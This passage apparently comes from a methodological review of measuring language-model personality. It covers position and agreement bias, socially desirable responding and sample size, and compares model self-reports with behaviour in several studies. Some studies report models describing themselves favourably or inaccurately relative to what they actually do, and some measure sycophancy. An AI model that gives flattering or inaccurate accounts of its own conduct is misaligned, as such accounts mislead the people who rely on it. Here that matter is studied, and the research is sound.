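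Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, presented pairs of portfolios, described by their expected return and risk, in both orders. They measured how strongly each model favored option A, listed first, over option B, with zero meaning no preference, and took half the difference between the two orders. Suppose a model prefers the safe portfolio by 2 points and the first option by 1. It favors A by 2 + 1 = 3 when A is safe and by −2 + 1 = −1 when A is risky. Half the difference is 2, which is the preference for the safe portfolio alone.

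They also counted how often seven open models chose the same position in both versions, which means that position alone settled the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. It happened in 14 percent of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42 percent of those where the two portfolios were about equally attractive to the model. Position bias is therefore worst in the kind of comparison that a trait battery should use, since comparisons with one clearly better portfolio are strong situations and don't belong in one.

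The size of the bias also varied from problem to problem, so subtracting one overall figure per model is not enough, and each problem needs its own swapped version. Asking for reasoning before the answer made the position bias larger in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, and in one of them the bias also changed direction.

After the correction, all 12 models were still risk-averse, but a stable ranking is harder to get. When the researchers put the same choices in a compact table, the seven open models remained risk-averse, but their new ranking, based on the published estimates, correlated only .14 with the original. Llama 3.1 8B went from the second most risk-averse to nearly neutral. Swapping the options removes position bias but not errors due to wording, so a battery also needs several wordings.

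Yes-or-no questions also need a reversed version, in which "no" means what "yes" meant in the original. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool was a wise choice in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. Most models said yes less often than they should have, which looks like caution. They then asked 16 of the models the reverse, for example whether using the tool would be a mistake. Four models, three of them versions of Qwen3.5, mostly answered "no" to both forms, so their apparent caution was mainly a preference for the word "no". The other 12 stayed cautious after the researchers separated out this preference, though five of them had mixed or unusable results on the reversed questions.

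Tasks with a numerical answer take more thought. In the card task, a preference for large numbers looks like boldness, so in half of the runs the researcher can ask how many cards the model wants to leave face down instead of how many it wants to turn over. The payoffs are the same, but the larger number is now the cautious answer.

Reversing the answer scale for every item does not balance out a model's bias toward the top of the scale, because the model still favors the top on every item. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale on only half the items, which would save researchers from writing items with reversed content, but nobody had tested this when they wrote.

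### False correlations and hidden ones

If the questionnaire and the battery share a bias, their scores can correlate strongly even when they don't measure the same trait. Suppose the questionnaire has 20 items and the battery has 20 tasks, with the same variances as in the earlier example. The table gives the correlation between the two scores in three cases.

| | Unrelated traits, same bias | Same trait, same bias | Same trait, unrelated biases |
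|---|---|---|---|
| Neither balanced | .81 | .95 | .14 |
| One balanced | 0 | .33 | .33 |
| Both balanced | 0 | .75 | .75 |

In the first column, where the bias is identical on the questionnaire and the tasks, questionnaire scores are unrelated to the behavior that the battery is supposed to measure, yet they correlate .81 with scores on the battery. Even if the two biases correlate only .30, the false correlation is .24, about the size of Mischel's "personality coefficient". If a high score on the tasks means less of the trait, the false correlation is negative.

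In the last column, by contrast, the questionnaire and the tasks have different biases, which shrink a real correlation of .75 to .14. A researcher who finds .14 with unbalanced measures therefore cannot conclude that self-reports are unrelated to behavior, and adding more tasks of the same kind won't show whether they are related.

Balancing one of the two measures is enough to prevent a false correlation, because a bias that cancels out of one score can't make that score vary with the other. Balancing both also recovers the real correlation. It is uncertain which column best describes current models. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was stable in direction and size within a questionnaire but less stable between questionnaires and tasks, which suggests that current models fall between having one fully shared bias and two unrelated ones.

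### Looking good

Balancing does not remove every shared error. A model that describes itself favorably agrees that it is considerate and denies that it starts quarrels. It responds to the content of the items, as an agreeable model would, so its answers move in opposite directions on forward and reverse items. In the response model of Meyer and colleagues, this pattern counts as trait. Even the 10 to 19 percent of variance that they assign to traits may therefore partly reflect how favorably models describe themselves.

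Zierahn and colleagues found signs of this bias. Four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable across their 244 models, with correlations of at least .92. They also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions and found that the training had shifted scores toward socially desirable traits. If models differ mainly in the size of this shift, their scores should vary along a single dimension from less to more desirable.

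Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured how easily models shift their answers toward what is socially desirable. Nine models answered a Big Five questionnaire in the role of 50 invented people with known personalities, once honestly and once with instructions to make a very good impression. With ordinary rating scales, scores moved significantly toward the desirable end for all 45 combinations of model and trait.

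The researchers then grouped the same 60 statements into 30 pairs. Each pair contained two about equally flattering statements on different traits, and the model had to choose the one that described it better. Only four of the 45 combinations shifted significantly in this format. It recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less well, although it collected half as many answers. The models were explicitly instructed to play a role, so these results show how far the answers can move rather than how far they normally do.

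A behavioral battery can use the same idea by offering choices that are about equally respectable. If one option is plainly what a responsible assistant should do, the task measures how well the model has learned that norm. This is one reason to define caution so that either choice is defensible.

### Whether models have dispositions at all

Of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues studied, 46 are open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, which are mostly not the models people use most. The other ten are proprietary models, such as GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.2, that have since been superseded. The proprietary models were less biased. Their bias was about the same as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, but an estimate of the correlation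 from ten models is very imprecise. The range of 81 to 90 percent therefore mainly describes smaller open models, and the share in the strongest current models could be a good deal lower.

The main analysis used one answer per item at a temperature of zero, which could exaggerate bias. A model that gives option A a 52 percent chance whenever it is undecided will pick A every time at temperature zero, but only slightly more than half the time under ordinary sampling. Meyer and colleagues think sampling would not change much, given the size of the effect. Some of their variants used the models' internal scores for each answer instead of generated text and produced the same pattern, which supports their view. Repeated sampling would be an easy way to check it.

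The instruments also come from research on people, and an item such as "I like to go to parties" has no clear meaning for a language model. Zierahn and colleagues found that the original human items did not adequately cover the traits they were meant to measure in models, but that items adapted for models could. Better items might reveal differences that the original ones miss.

For these reasons, Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models lack dispositions. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, provide some evidence for this caution. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral each word is, five times per word. They separated what all models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, noise, and each model's distinctive responses to particular words. These distinctive responses made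 up 16.9 percent of the variance on average. They were also coherent, because a model's distinctive responses on one scale were easier to predict from its own on the other 13 than from those of other models.

Stable differences between models therefore remain after removing noise and any general lean toward high or low numbers. But these differences are in how models respond to particular words. They correspond to the model-by-task variance of a behavioral battery, which is error in a score for a broad trait. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether they predict what a model does outside the rating task.

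## Which differences are compared: settings, personas or models

Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score the most, partly because nearly all of them are tall. It would predict scoring much better across the whole population. Statisticians call this problem restricted range, meaning that a correlation shrinks when respondents differ little.

Researchers who study language models can choose how much their respondents differ. They can vary one model's settings, such as the temperature, the random seed (a number that fixes the random draws) and the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation). They can also give one model many personas, or compare many models in their default state.

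Comparisons between settings, personas and models answer different questions, so their results can differ. Fast typists often make fewer mistakes than slow ones, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when hurrying. Similarly, a questionnaire could rank different models correctly but miss small shifts within one model.

### The same error, three reliabilities

Suppose a task scores behavior from 1 to 5, and the particular task and run add error with a standard deviation of .60. The table shows how reliable the scores are if true average behavior varies a lot between personas, modestly between models and hardly at all between settings. The standard deviations for personas, models and settings are invented for illustration.

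| Respondents | Standard deviation of true average behavior | Reliability, 1 task | Reliability, 10 tasks | Tasks needed for .80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, many personas | 1.00 | .74 | .97 | 2 |
| Many models, no persona | .30 | .20 | .71 | 16 |
| One model, many settings | .05 | .01 | .06 | 576 |

The tasks are equally noisy in every row. If self-report scores correlate .45 with true average behavior, they will correlate .44 with a ten-task composite across personas, .38 across models and .11 across settings. Even .11 is an overestimate, because it assumes that the questionnaire measures the small differences between settings without error.

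Random seeds are the extreme case. If the questionnaire and the task run in separate conversations, sharing a seed gives them nothing meaningful in common, so the expected correlation between them across seeds is about zero even for a model that describes itself perfectly.

### Twelve models under 27 settings

For *The Personality Illusion*, Pengrui Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, the ability to control one's impulses and pursue goals. They ran each model under 27 settings, each with one of three system prompts: an empty prompt, "You are a helpful assistant" or "Respond to instructions".

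The behavioral tasks covered four areas. To measure risk-taking, the researchers asked how many of 32 cards the model would turn over. For social bias, the model assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups. For honesty, it answered a question and rated its confidence, then rated its confidence in the same answer again. This gave one score for overconfidence and another for consistency. For sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after the user took the opposite side.

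Han and colleagues tested whether each of the six traits predicted each of the five behavior scores within each model. About 24 percent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those were in the direction that research on people would suggest. The published percentages imply about 84 significant associations out of 350, with 44 in the expected direction. The share of significant associations in the expected direction was highest for agreeableness, at 75 percent, and lowest for neuroticism, at 30 percent.

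Han and colleagues conclude that self-reports do not reliably predict behavior. But their associations come from comparing each model with itself under different settings, where true differences are likely to be smallest. This is good evidence that a model's questionnaire answers do not track its small shifts in behavior between settings, but much weaker evidence on whether models that describe themselves as more agreeable behave more agreeably than other models.

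If the scores were unrelated, about 5 percent of the associations should have been significant, but 24 percent were. The system prompts may explain the excess by shifting both scores. For example, "You are a helpful assistant" might happen to raise a model's agreeableness score and lower the number of cards it turns over. All the runs with that prompt would then shift together, making the 27 settings statistically closer to three respondents than to 27. Unless the analysis fully accounts for this, chance associations will often look significant, and about half will have the wrong sign.

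### Counting signs is not averaging behavior

*The Personality Illusion* summarizes its results by how often the direction of an association matched research on people, with 50 percent expected by chance. Each trait scored between 45 and 62 percent. This score pools several tasks without first averaging each respondent's behavior across them, so it is not a composite. Counting directions does not reduce the error in each association, and it ignores the association's size. Four correlations of .50, .40, −.05 and −.05 would score 50 percent, the same as chance, although they average .20.

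The sign count is still informative, because with 27 independent respondents a true correlation of .20 would come out positive about 84 percent of the time. The observed shares were close to 50 percent over hundreds of associations, so even a modest general relation across settings is unlikely, though the associations are not independent.

The study could not have tested a composite for one trait, because its tasks measure behaviors as different as turning over cards, sorting words by social group and overstating one's confidence. Even if research on people links agreeableness to each of these, averaging them would not produce an agreeableness score. A later study from the same group, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, notes that the earlier work relied on broad traits, which predict specific behaviors weakly even in people.

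Grouping models by size also changed some results. Higher agreeableness scores were associated with more sycophancy among the larger models, as expected, but with less among the smaller ones. Both associations were statistically significant, but with 12 models in all, one or two unusual models could have produced either one. The version accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 has the same overall conclusions.

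### Personas that changed the answers but not the acts

Han and colleagues also gave the models personas, which should have widened the differences in both self-reports and behavior. They wrote one agreeable persona and one with strong self-regulation, each in three styles. They then checked whether they could tell from a model's scores that a persona was active.

It was easy to tell from the questionnaires whether a persona was active. A one-standard-deviation increase in reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the agreeable persona was active by 37 to 81, depending on the prompting style. Sycophancy was a poor clue, since the same increase in sycophancy multiplied those odds by only 0.95 to 1.38. The self-regulation persona also changed the matching questionnaire score and raised reported conscientiousness even more, but the number of cards turned over did not reliably indicate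 whether that persona was active.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a questionnaire to check that a model has adopted a persona. The evidence about behavior is narrower, because each persona had only one task. The card prompt also included the numbers and values of good and bad cards and an instruction to maximize points. A model that can do the arithmetic can find the best answer whatever its persona, so the task is a strong situation. The sycophancy task is also debatable, since an agreeable person can stay friendly without changing their mind about a moral dilemma.

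Personas do affect behavior on some other tests. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) reports that personality prompts change models' performance on tests of capability and safety.

### One prompt behind both scores

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025), found a much closer match between self-report and behavior. They built personas from 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and added qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely" to create nine levels of each Big Five trait, or 45 profiles. They combined each profile with 50 short biographies to produce 2,250 personality prompts.

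Four models, including GPT-4o, answered a 300-item questionnaire under each prompt and wrote up to 1.125 million social media posts under the same prompts. The program Apply Magic Sauce then estimated personality from the posts. The questionnaire and text scores for the same trait correlated .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire captures the personality a model expresses in its behavior.

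The prompt could produce both scores without the model having any trait of its own. A model told that it is "extremely talkative" can agree that it is the life of the party and then write chatty posts, following the prompt both times. If the level in the prompt correlates .90 with the questionnaire score and .75 with the text score, and nothing else connects the two scores, they will correlate .90 × .75 ≈ .68.

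The real figures are close to these. In 11 of the 12 models that received such prompts, the prompted level correlated at least .80 on average with the questionnaire score. In the four models that wrote posts, it correlated between .68 and .82 on average with the text score. The comparison is rough, because these figures cover only prompts that targeted the trait being scored, while the .67 covers all 2,250 prompts. It still shows that the prompt alone can explain a correlation of .67.

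A researcher could test this by comparing only personas with the same prompted level. If the two scores correlated .75 overall instead of .68, their correlation with the prompted level held constant would be about .26. The questionnaire would then predict something about the posts that the researcher could not have predicted from the prompt. A stricter test would leave out the adjectives and use only the biographies, which contain details such as "I like to remodel homes". Serapio-García and colleagues used such prompts to compare questionnaires with each other, but not for the posts. Even a biography could affect both scores, since mentioning parties would presumably raise extraversion on each.

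The shared prompt matters less to a developer creating a persona. The developer wants to know whether the model's writing reflects the described character, and in this study it did. The study provides little evidence about whether a questionnaire can reveal an unknown tendency in a model without a persona.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because nobody assigns people to nine levels from extremely low to extremely high. If people's scores were spread 2.2 times as widely, with the same underlying relation and the same error, their correlation of .38 would rise to .67. Writing posts is a single kind of task, so the study doesn't test consistency across situations. Serapio-García and colleagues call for more varied tasks and conversations with several turns.

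### Chatbots judged by people

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, used the same adjectives but tested the personas in five tasks, with people as judges. They wrote 100 personality prompts, each setting one Big Five trait extremely high or extremely low. They combined every prompt with every task to make 500 chatbots, all running on GPT-4o at temperature zero. Each of 500 people talked to one chatbot and then rated its personality on a 15-item questionnaire, with three items per trait.

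The chatbots answered longer questionnaires about themselves with the personality description in the prompt. The table gives the correlations between their self-reports and the people's ratings.

| Trait | Job interview | Public service | Social support | Travel planning | Guided learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .54 | .58 | .58 | .60 | .56 | .57 |
| Neuroticism | .31 | .30 | .13 | .49 | .34 | .31 |
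| Conscientiousness | .28 | .47 | −.03 | .39 | .03 | .23 |
| Openness | .19 | .25 | .15 | .33 | .14 | .21 |
| Extraversion | .19 | .40 | .03 | .28 | .05 | .19 |

With 100 chatbots per task, two correlations can easily differ by .25 by chance. But agreeableness was clearly evident in every task, and the other traits were less evident.

The chatbots' self-reports mostly matched the prompt. On the targeted trait, chatbots set to "high" scored between 4.47 and 5.00 on average, and those set to "low" between 1.01 and 1.75. People often saw much less difference. In job interviews, they rated the extremely extraverted chatbots 3.70 for extraversion and the extremely introverted ones 3.40. Agreeableness ratings in the same task differed more, at 4.20 for high and 1.57 for low. In the social support task, chatbots set to low conscientiousness were rated slightly more conscientious than those set to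 high (3.97 against 3.93).

Prompt wording can therefore determine a chatbot's self-report without much affecting its behavior. A chatbot interviewer has to ask questions and listen to the answers whether it is outgoing or shy, so the role leaves little room to show extraversion. Social media posts leave much more, which may partly explain why Serapio-García and colleagues found higher correlations. Their text scores also pooled many posts, while each chatbot here was scored by one judge on one conversation.

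Zou and colleagues take the low correlations as a reason not to rely on self-reports when evaluating a chatbot's personality. But the average over all traits and tasks is about .30, only slightly below the .36 correlation between people's self-reports and other people's ratings of them in a meta-analysis they cite. The chatbots came that close even though their judges had just met them, but their personas were far more extreme than ordinary people, which should have made agreement easier.

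The same data could be used to test averaging, because every personality prompt appears in all five tasks. A researcher could treat each prompt as one respondent and average its five ratings. If ratings from two tasks correlate .20, the composite formula predicts that averaging will raise the correlation with rated behavior from .19 to .32 for extraversion and from .23 to .38 for conscientiousness. The five ratings come from different judges, so part of any gain would come from averaging out the judges' errors. A higher correlation would still describe how well GPT-4o plays assigned characters in different tasks.

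### How many models a study needs

Adding tasks makes each model's score more accurate but does not increase the number of models in the sample. With 25 models, the number that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested, an observed correlation of .30 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −.11 to .62. That range includes both no relation and a relation stronger than most in personality psychology. Narrowing the interval to about .10 on either side of the estimate would take roughly 320 models.

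Adding tasks does help indirectly, because it strengthens the correlation and so makes it easier to detect. The table uses the example in which each task correlates .20 with the self-report score and .20 with each other task. Its last column gives the number of models needed for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

| Tasks | True correlation | 95% interval if 25 models show exactly this correlation | Models needed |
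|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | −.21 to .55 | 194 |
| 5 | .33 | −.07 to .64 | 70 |
| 20 | .41 | .02 to .69 | 45 |
| Unlimited | .45 | .07 to .72 | 37 |

Using 20 tasks instead of one reduces the number of models needed by about three quarters. Adding more tasks reduces it only a little further, and never below 37.

Adding settings or personas does not compensate for having few models. Twelve models under 27 settings give 324 rows of data, but only 12 respondents for studying how models differ. With 12 respondents, a correlation of .30 has an interval of −.33 to .75, compared with .20 to .40 for 324 independent respondents. *The Personality Illusion* uses mixed-effects models, a statistical method that can account for this grouping but cannot compensate for the small number of language models. Similarly, 2,250 personas can show very precisely how one model plays roles, but the evidence that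 other models do the same comes from the four models that wrote posts.

Even separate models are not fully independent. Developers often train models in the same family on similar data with similar methods, so those models may answer questionnaires and behave in similar ways. Eight of the 12 models in *The Personality Illusion* came from two families, Llama and Qwen.

Suppose a study has 25 models in five equal families, and family accounts for 60 percent of the variance in both self-report and behavior. The correlation is about as uncertain as one from ten independent models, and the interval around .30 widens to roughly −.40 to .78. On the same assumption, the 244 models from 49 families in the study by Zierahn and colleagues would give about as much precision as 100 independent models. A researcher who can add only a few more models should therefore choose them from new families. To estimate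 the uncertainty, the researcher can repeatedly draw random samples of whole families, rather than single models, and recalculate the correlation each time.

Including base models, which have not had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can widen the range, but their self-reports are often mostly noise. Han and colleagues found that this training made questionnaire profiles less variable and moved them toward higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism. When Serapio-García and colleagues gave models two Big Five questionnaires, scores for the same trait across the two correlated between −.01 and .05 on average in base models, compared with .28 to .90 in instruction-tuned ones.

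Mixing the two kinds of model can also create a misleading correlation. If assistant training makes models describe themselves as agreeable and also answer politely, the two scores will correlate across the whole sample, even if self-reports don't predict politeness among the assistants people use. Researchers should calculate the correlation separately within each kind.

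## Averaged behavior compared with self-description across models

Two large studies from 2026 each compared the self-reports of 25 separate models with their behavior across many prompts. In the first, people rated the models' answers to 20 everyday prompts, and in the second, the models gave advice in more than 2,000 situations. Neither study found that self-reports reliably predict average behavior, but the first is a weaker test of averaging than its size suggests.

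### A questionnaire written for language models

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduced 300 items about assistant behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, to rule out the use of items written for humans as the reason for low correlations. One item reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Most items used a five-point agreement scale, and 60 described a scenario with four possible responses. Each model answered every item 30 times in separate conversations. The 25 models came from 17 developers and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded.

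Contreras then looked for groups of agreement items whose answers varied together, and kept 100 items that formed five factors. The scores were very repeatable, since averages over the first 15 runs correlated at least .965 with averages over the last 15 for every factor.

To measure behavior, Contreras wrote four prompts for each factor and gave each prompt to every model five times, producing 2,500 responses. One verbosity prompt asked for the difference between a crocodile and an alligator. In one deference prompt, a user planned to boil an expensive steak. One guardedness prompt asked for a scene in a thriller where a character gets a fake driver's license. Three LLM judges scored all the responses, and 151 people scored 300 of them. Every response received a score on all five factors, whichever factor its prompt targeted.

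| Factor | What a high human rating means | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | The response gives more information than the user asked for | .40 | .31 | .71 |
| Responsiveness | It addresses the user's own situation | .18 | .47 | .26 |
| Boldness | It takes an original approach | .10 | .50 | .14 |
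| Deference | It defers to the user instead of offering a judgment | −.10 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | It holds back from engaging with the request | −.14 | .62 | −.18 |

The five correlations average .09, with a 95 percent interval of −.07 to .18. The human ratings and the judges' scores correlate at .51 on average. The models therefore differ in ways that both people and judges can detect, but the self-reports mostly fail to predict those differences.

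### The correction for guardedness and verbosity

Noisy ratings could explain a low correlation. To correct for them, Contreras first split each model's human ratings randomly in half, correlated the two halves across the 25 models and applied the Spearman-Brown formula. For guardedness this gave a reliability of .62, the highest of the five. The self-report scores had a reliability of .975, so the two measures could correlate at most √(.62 × .975) = .78, even if they reflected exactly the same tendency. Dividing the observed correlation by this maximum gives −.14 / .78 = −.18. The correction can enlarge a correlation but can't change its sign, so it doesn't support the idea that noisy ratings are hiding a positive relation.

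For verbosity, the maximum is √(.31 × .994) = .56, and .40 / .56 = .71. Taken at face value, this ratio suggests that models can describe their own verbosity quite well.

That conclusion depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano described itself as far less verbose than any other model, 3.7 standard deviations below the average, and people also rated it the least verbose. The correlation calculated from the published scores for individual models is .35, slightly below the reported .40, and it falls to .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. Contreras ran a similar check by leaving out one developer at a time, and the correlation ranged from .20 to .47.

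Word counts cast further doubt on the .71. A model's average response length over all 100 of its responses involves no rater error, yet it correlates only .12 with self-reported verbosity. However, the questionnaire covers disclaimers, background and offers of further help more than length. The number of offers of further help in a model's responses correlates .35 with its self-report.

### How far the study tests averaging

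The human scores average over fewer prompts than the design suggests. People rated only 300 responses, so each model's score depends on between 7 (for GPT-5.4) and 19 of them. The rated responses also came from different prompts for different models, so a model could look guarded partly because more of its rated responses came from prompts like the one about the fake license.

The reliability estimate doesn't detect this problem because random halves of a model's ratings share many prompts, and often the same responses. Any effect of those prompts therefore appears in both halves and counts as reliable. Ratings from new prompts would probably agree less with the existing ratings than the two halves agree with each other, and if so, the correction should be larger.

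Most of the prompts also give a model little opportunity to show any particular trait. For example, a question about how many litter boxes two cats need leaves little room for guardedness. When Contreras used only the four prompts written for each factor, the average correlation fell from .09 to about .01, with guardedness rising from −.14 to .35 and responsiveness falling from .18 to −.42. With so few prompts and typically five to nine ratings per model, neither of these new correlations is trustworthy. The human ratings of responsiveness on its four prompts had a reliability of about zero, so they provided no stable measure to compare with the self-reports.

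The LLM judges provide a better test in one respect, because they scored the same 100 responses from every model. Their scores still correlated only .13 with self-reports on average, and the correlations were near zero for every factor except responsiveness. The judges agreed closely with one another about guardedness, so noise in their scores is unlikely to explain the near-zero correlation for that factor.

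Averaging across all prompts raised the correlation between self-reported verbosity and the human ratings from .22, the mean for single prompts, to .40. The other four factors had single-prompt correlations indistinguishable from zero, so there was little correlation for averaging to increase.

### What a larger battery could change

With 25 models, a correlation of −.14 is compatible with values from about −.51 to .27. Correcting the top of that range for noisy ratings gives only .27 / .78 = .35, so the data are hard to reconcile with a strong relation for guardedness on prompts like these. For responsiveness, the same calculation allows a corrected correlation as high as .79, so a strong relation remains possible.

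The average over the five factors is more precise. The upper limit of its interval is .18, and the average maximum is .65, so perfectly measured ratings would raise the limit to about .28. If the reliability over fresh prompts were only half the published figures, the limit would be about .39. More prompts of the same kind could reveal a modest relation but probably not a strong one.

Adding prompts designed to elicit a particular trait might help more. The .35 correlation for guardedness came from the only four prompts designed to elicit it. If such prompts correlate .20 with each other, the composite formula predicts a correlation of about .45 with twenty of them. A researcher could write sixteen more, have people rate every model on all twenty, and see whether the correlation rises or disappears. A larger sample would also help, since Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation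 of .40 would take about 50 models.

Adding more behavioral tasks cannot fix problems in the questionnaire, however. In the published scoring key, disagreement raises the score on all 29 responsiveness items and all 26 deference items, while agreement raises it on every item for the other three factors. A general tendency to agree would therefore lower the first two scores and raise the rest. The self-reports fit that pattern. Responsiveness correlates −.63 with boldness and .43 with deference, and deference correlates −.64 with guardedness. Real differences between models could produce the same correlations, but this response bias could also hide a real link to behavior. Contreras acknowledges that agreement bias may make the scales look more consistent than they are. Scores from the agreement items and the scenario items for the same tendencies were also unrelated, with an average correlation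 of −.07, which is another warning sign.

Earlier versions of the paper averaged items scored in opposite directions, and a positive correlation for guardedness disappeared when Contreras fixed the error.

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger battery, giving 18 models 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, three times each. The models could search the web, run code and question a simulated user. An LLM judge classified each run on 23 habits, including when the model asks questions and whether it states its assumptions. To see whether the habits carry over to new tasks, the researchers repeatedly split the tasks in half and compared each model's profile on one half with all 18 profiles on the other. Each model's closest match was its own profile about 90 percent of the time.

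Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about each habit ten times, with the options shuffled. Their most frequent answer matched their most common behavior on 50.9 percent of the habits, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reached 69.6 percent, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 34.8 percent. Self-reports were therefore wrong about half the time, even though behavior was measured across many tasks. A model could get many answers right just by knowing what assistants usually do, so the result is weak evidence about whether self-reports can distinguish one model from another.

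### When judges and self-reports share a standard

Responsiveness was the only factor in Contreras's study where self-reports seemed to agree with the LLM judges. Self-reports correlated .53 with the judges' scores but .18 with the human ratings. A researcher who had used only LLM judges could have concluded that the responsiveness scale was valid.

The judges scored many more responses, which made their averages less noisy, but this seems to explain only part of the difference, because correcting the human figure for noise raises it only to .26. The difference also doesn't seem to come from superficial features, such as response length, formatting and exclamation marks, raising both the judges' scores and the questionnaire scores. When Contreras statistically controlled for those three features, the correlation with the judges rose to .67.

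Contreras suggests that training gives models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. Models that have learned this idea more fully would describe themselves as more responsive and also write in the style that judges recognize as responsive. The self-reports and the judges' scores would then correlate because both reflect the same idea, even if users, who may be looking for something else, did not find the responses better suited to their situation.

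The evidence suggests that no single quality explains all three sets of scores. Self-reports correlate .53 with judges' ratings, which correlate .59 with human ratings. If a single quality explained all three, self-reports should correlate with human ratings at least .53 × .59 = .31. The observed correlation is .18, but with 25 models chance could explain the shortfall. A direct test of the difference between .53 and .18 gives a p-value of .042, which would not remain significant after adjusting for tests of five factors.

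Contreras took the usual precautions of using judges from three companies and having none score a model from its own. This prevents direct favoritism but not errors that models from different companies share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even across providers. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they reason independently, because they saw the same test material or because their training had a common source, so agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

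Adding tasks strengthens such a false correlation, as it strengthens one caused by any other bias that the questionnaire and the tasks share. A study that relies on LLM judges therefore needs human ratings of at least some responses and should calculate the trait-behavior correlation separately for the human and LLM ratings.

Judges can also reduce a trait to something easy to count. Their verbosity scores correlated .87 with word count, while human ratings correlated .44. People apparently distinguished a long answer from one that gave more than the user wanted.

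### Advice in more than 2,000 situations

Taubenfeld and colleagues, a team from Google Research and two universities, sampled far more situations. They started with 260 statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, kept the 155 that could describe a way of giving advice, and rewrote each one to do so. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation that upset people try this.

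A language model turned each statement into 16 scenarios in which a user must choose between two actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. The team kept a scenario only if three people agreed that it tested the statement. To check the reviewers' attention, the team secretly paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8 to 87 percent. The models then answered every scenario 20 times. The LLM judge only had to match each answer to one of two descriptions, which is simpler than rating responsiveness. The researchers checked 100 of its decisions, and all were correct.

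When all ten people who judged a scenario chose the same action, the leading models almost always agreed with them. When 80 to 90 percent of the people agreed, those models recommended the opposite action in 15 to 20 percent of cases. In one scenario, a manager was as frightened of layoffs as the rest of the team. Nine out of ten people advised hiding the fear, while Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it.

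To compare behavior with self-reports, the researchers asked the models to rate their agreement with the rewritten statements from 1 to 7. They used only scenarios in which less than 70 percent of people agreed, so that models could not just follow an obvious norm. All 25 models rated themselves below 4 on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

The midpoints of the two scales don't correspond, so this gap is less damaging than it appears. More tempting scenarios could move every model above 50 percent without changing the models' order.

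The self-reports also predicted that order poorly. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. The first version of the paper shows this in a scatter plot without correlation coefficients, so the strength of the relation is hard to compare with Contreras's .09. Including the scenarios on which people agreed made the relation even weaker.

The result is unlikely to come from using too few scenarios. Even if two scenarios for the same trait correlate only .05, averaging 100 of them gives a reliability of .84. The statements and scenarios also match closely in content, so a vague questionnaire is an unlikely explanation too. But the first version of the paper does not report how strongly the scenarios for a trait correlate, so it doesn't show whether their average reflects a single tendency.

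The scenarios also cover only one kind of behavior, giving advice when forced to choose. The researchers limited answers to two sentences and told models to commit to one action. Without the instruction to commit, most models said that either choice could be right. Taubenfeld and colleagues compare this instruction to a user who insists on a clear answer, which is realistic, but it stops a model that would normally tell the user to check their savings first from showing that caution. The scores therefore may not predict how impulsively a model acts when it books a trip itself.

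The self-report comparison has no human benchmark either. The participants chose actions but did not fill in the questionnaire, so the study cannot show how well people's answers to it would predict those choices. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) does include a human benchmark, in which people's questionnaire scores helped predict which responses they found similar to their own thinking. It also compares how each language model's traits rank against one another in questionnaires and in realistic scenarios. The average rank correlations were .26 and .11 for two Big Five questionnaires, and about .30 for two questionnaires on values.

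Taubenfeld and colleagues ran a similar comparison within each model, testing whether its advice followed a statement more often when it agreed with that statement more strongly. The results were inconsistent, and for several traits stronger agreement went with advice that matched less often. They interpret this as a lack of any reliable relation rather than evidence of a reversed one. In an April 2026 summary for Google's website, they wrote more cautiously that the gap suggests "potential limitations" of self-reports and that settling the debate was beyond the scope of their work.

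## Narrow questionnaires as the alternative to broad batteries

Averaging over many tasks makes the behavioral measure as broad as the trait score. A researcher can also leave the task as it is and narrow the questionnaire to the behavior that the task measures. For example, the researcher can ask the model whether it intends to stick to its answer when a user disagrees, rather than whether it is considerate of other people's feelings.

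### The matching principle

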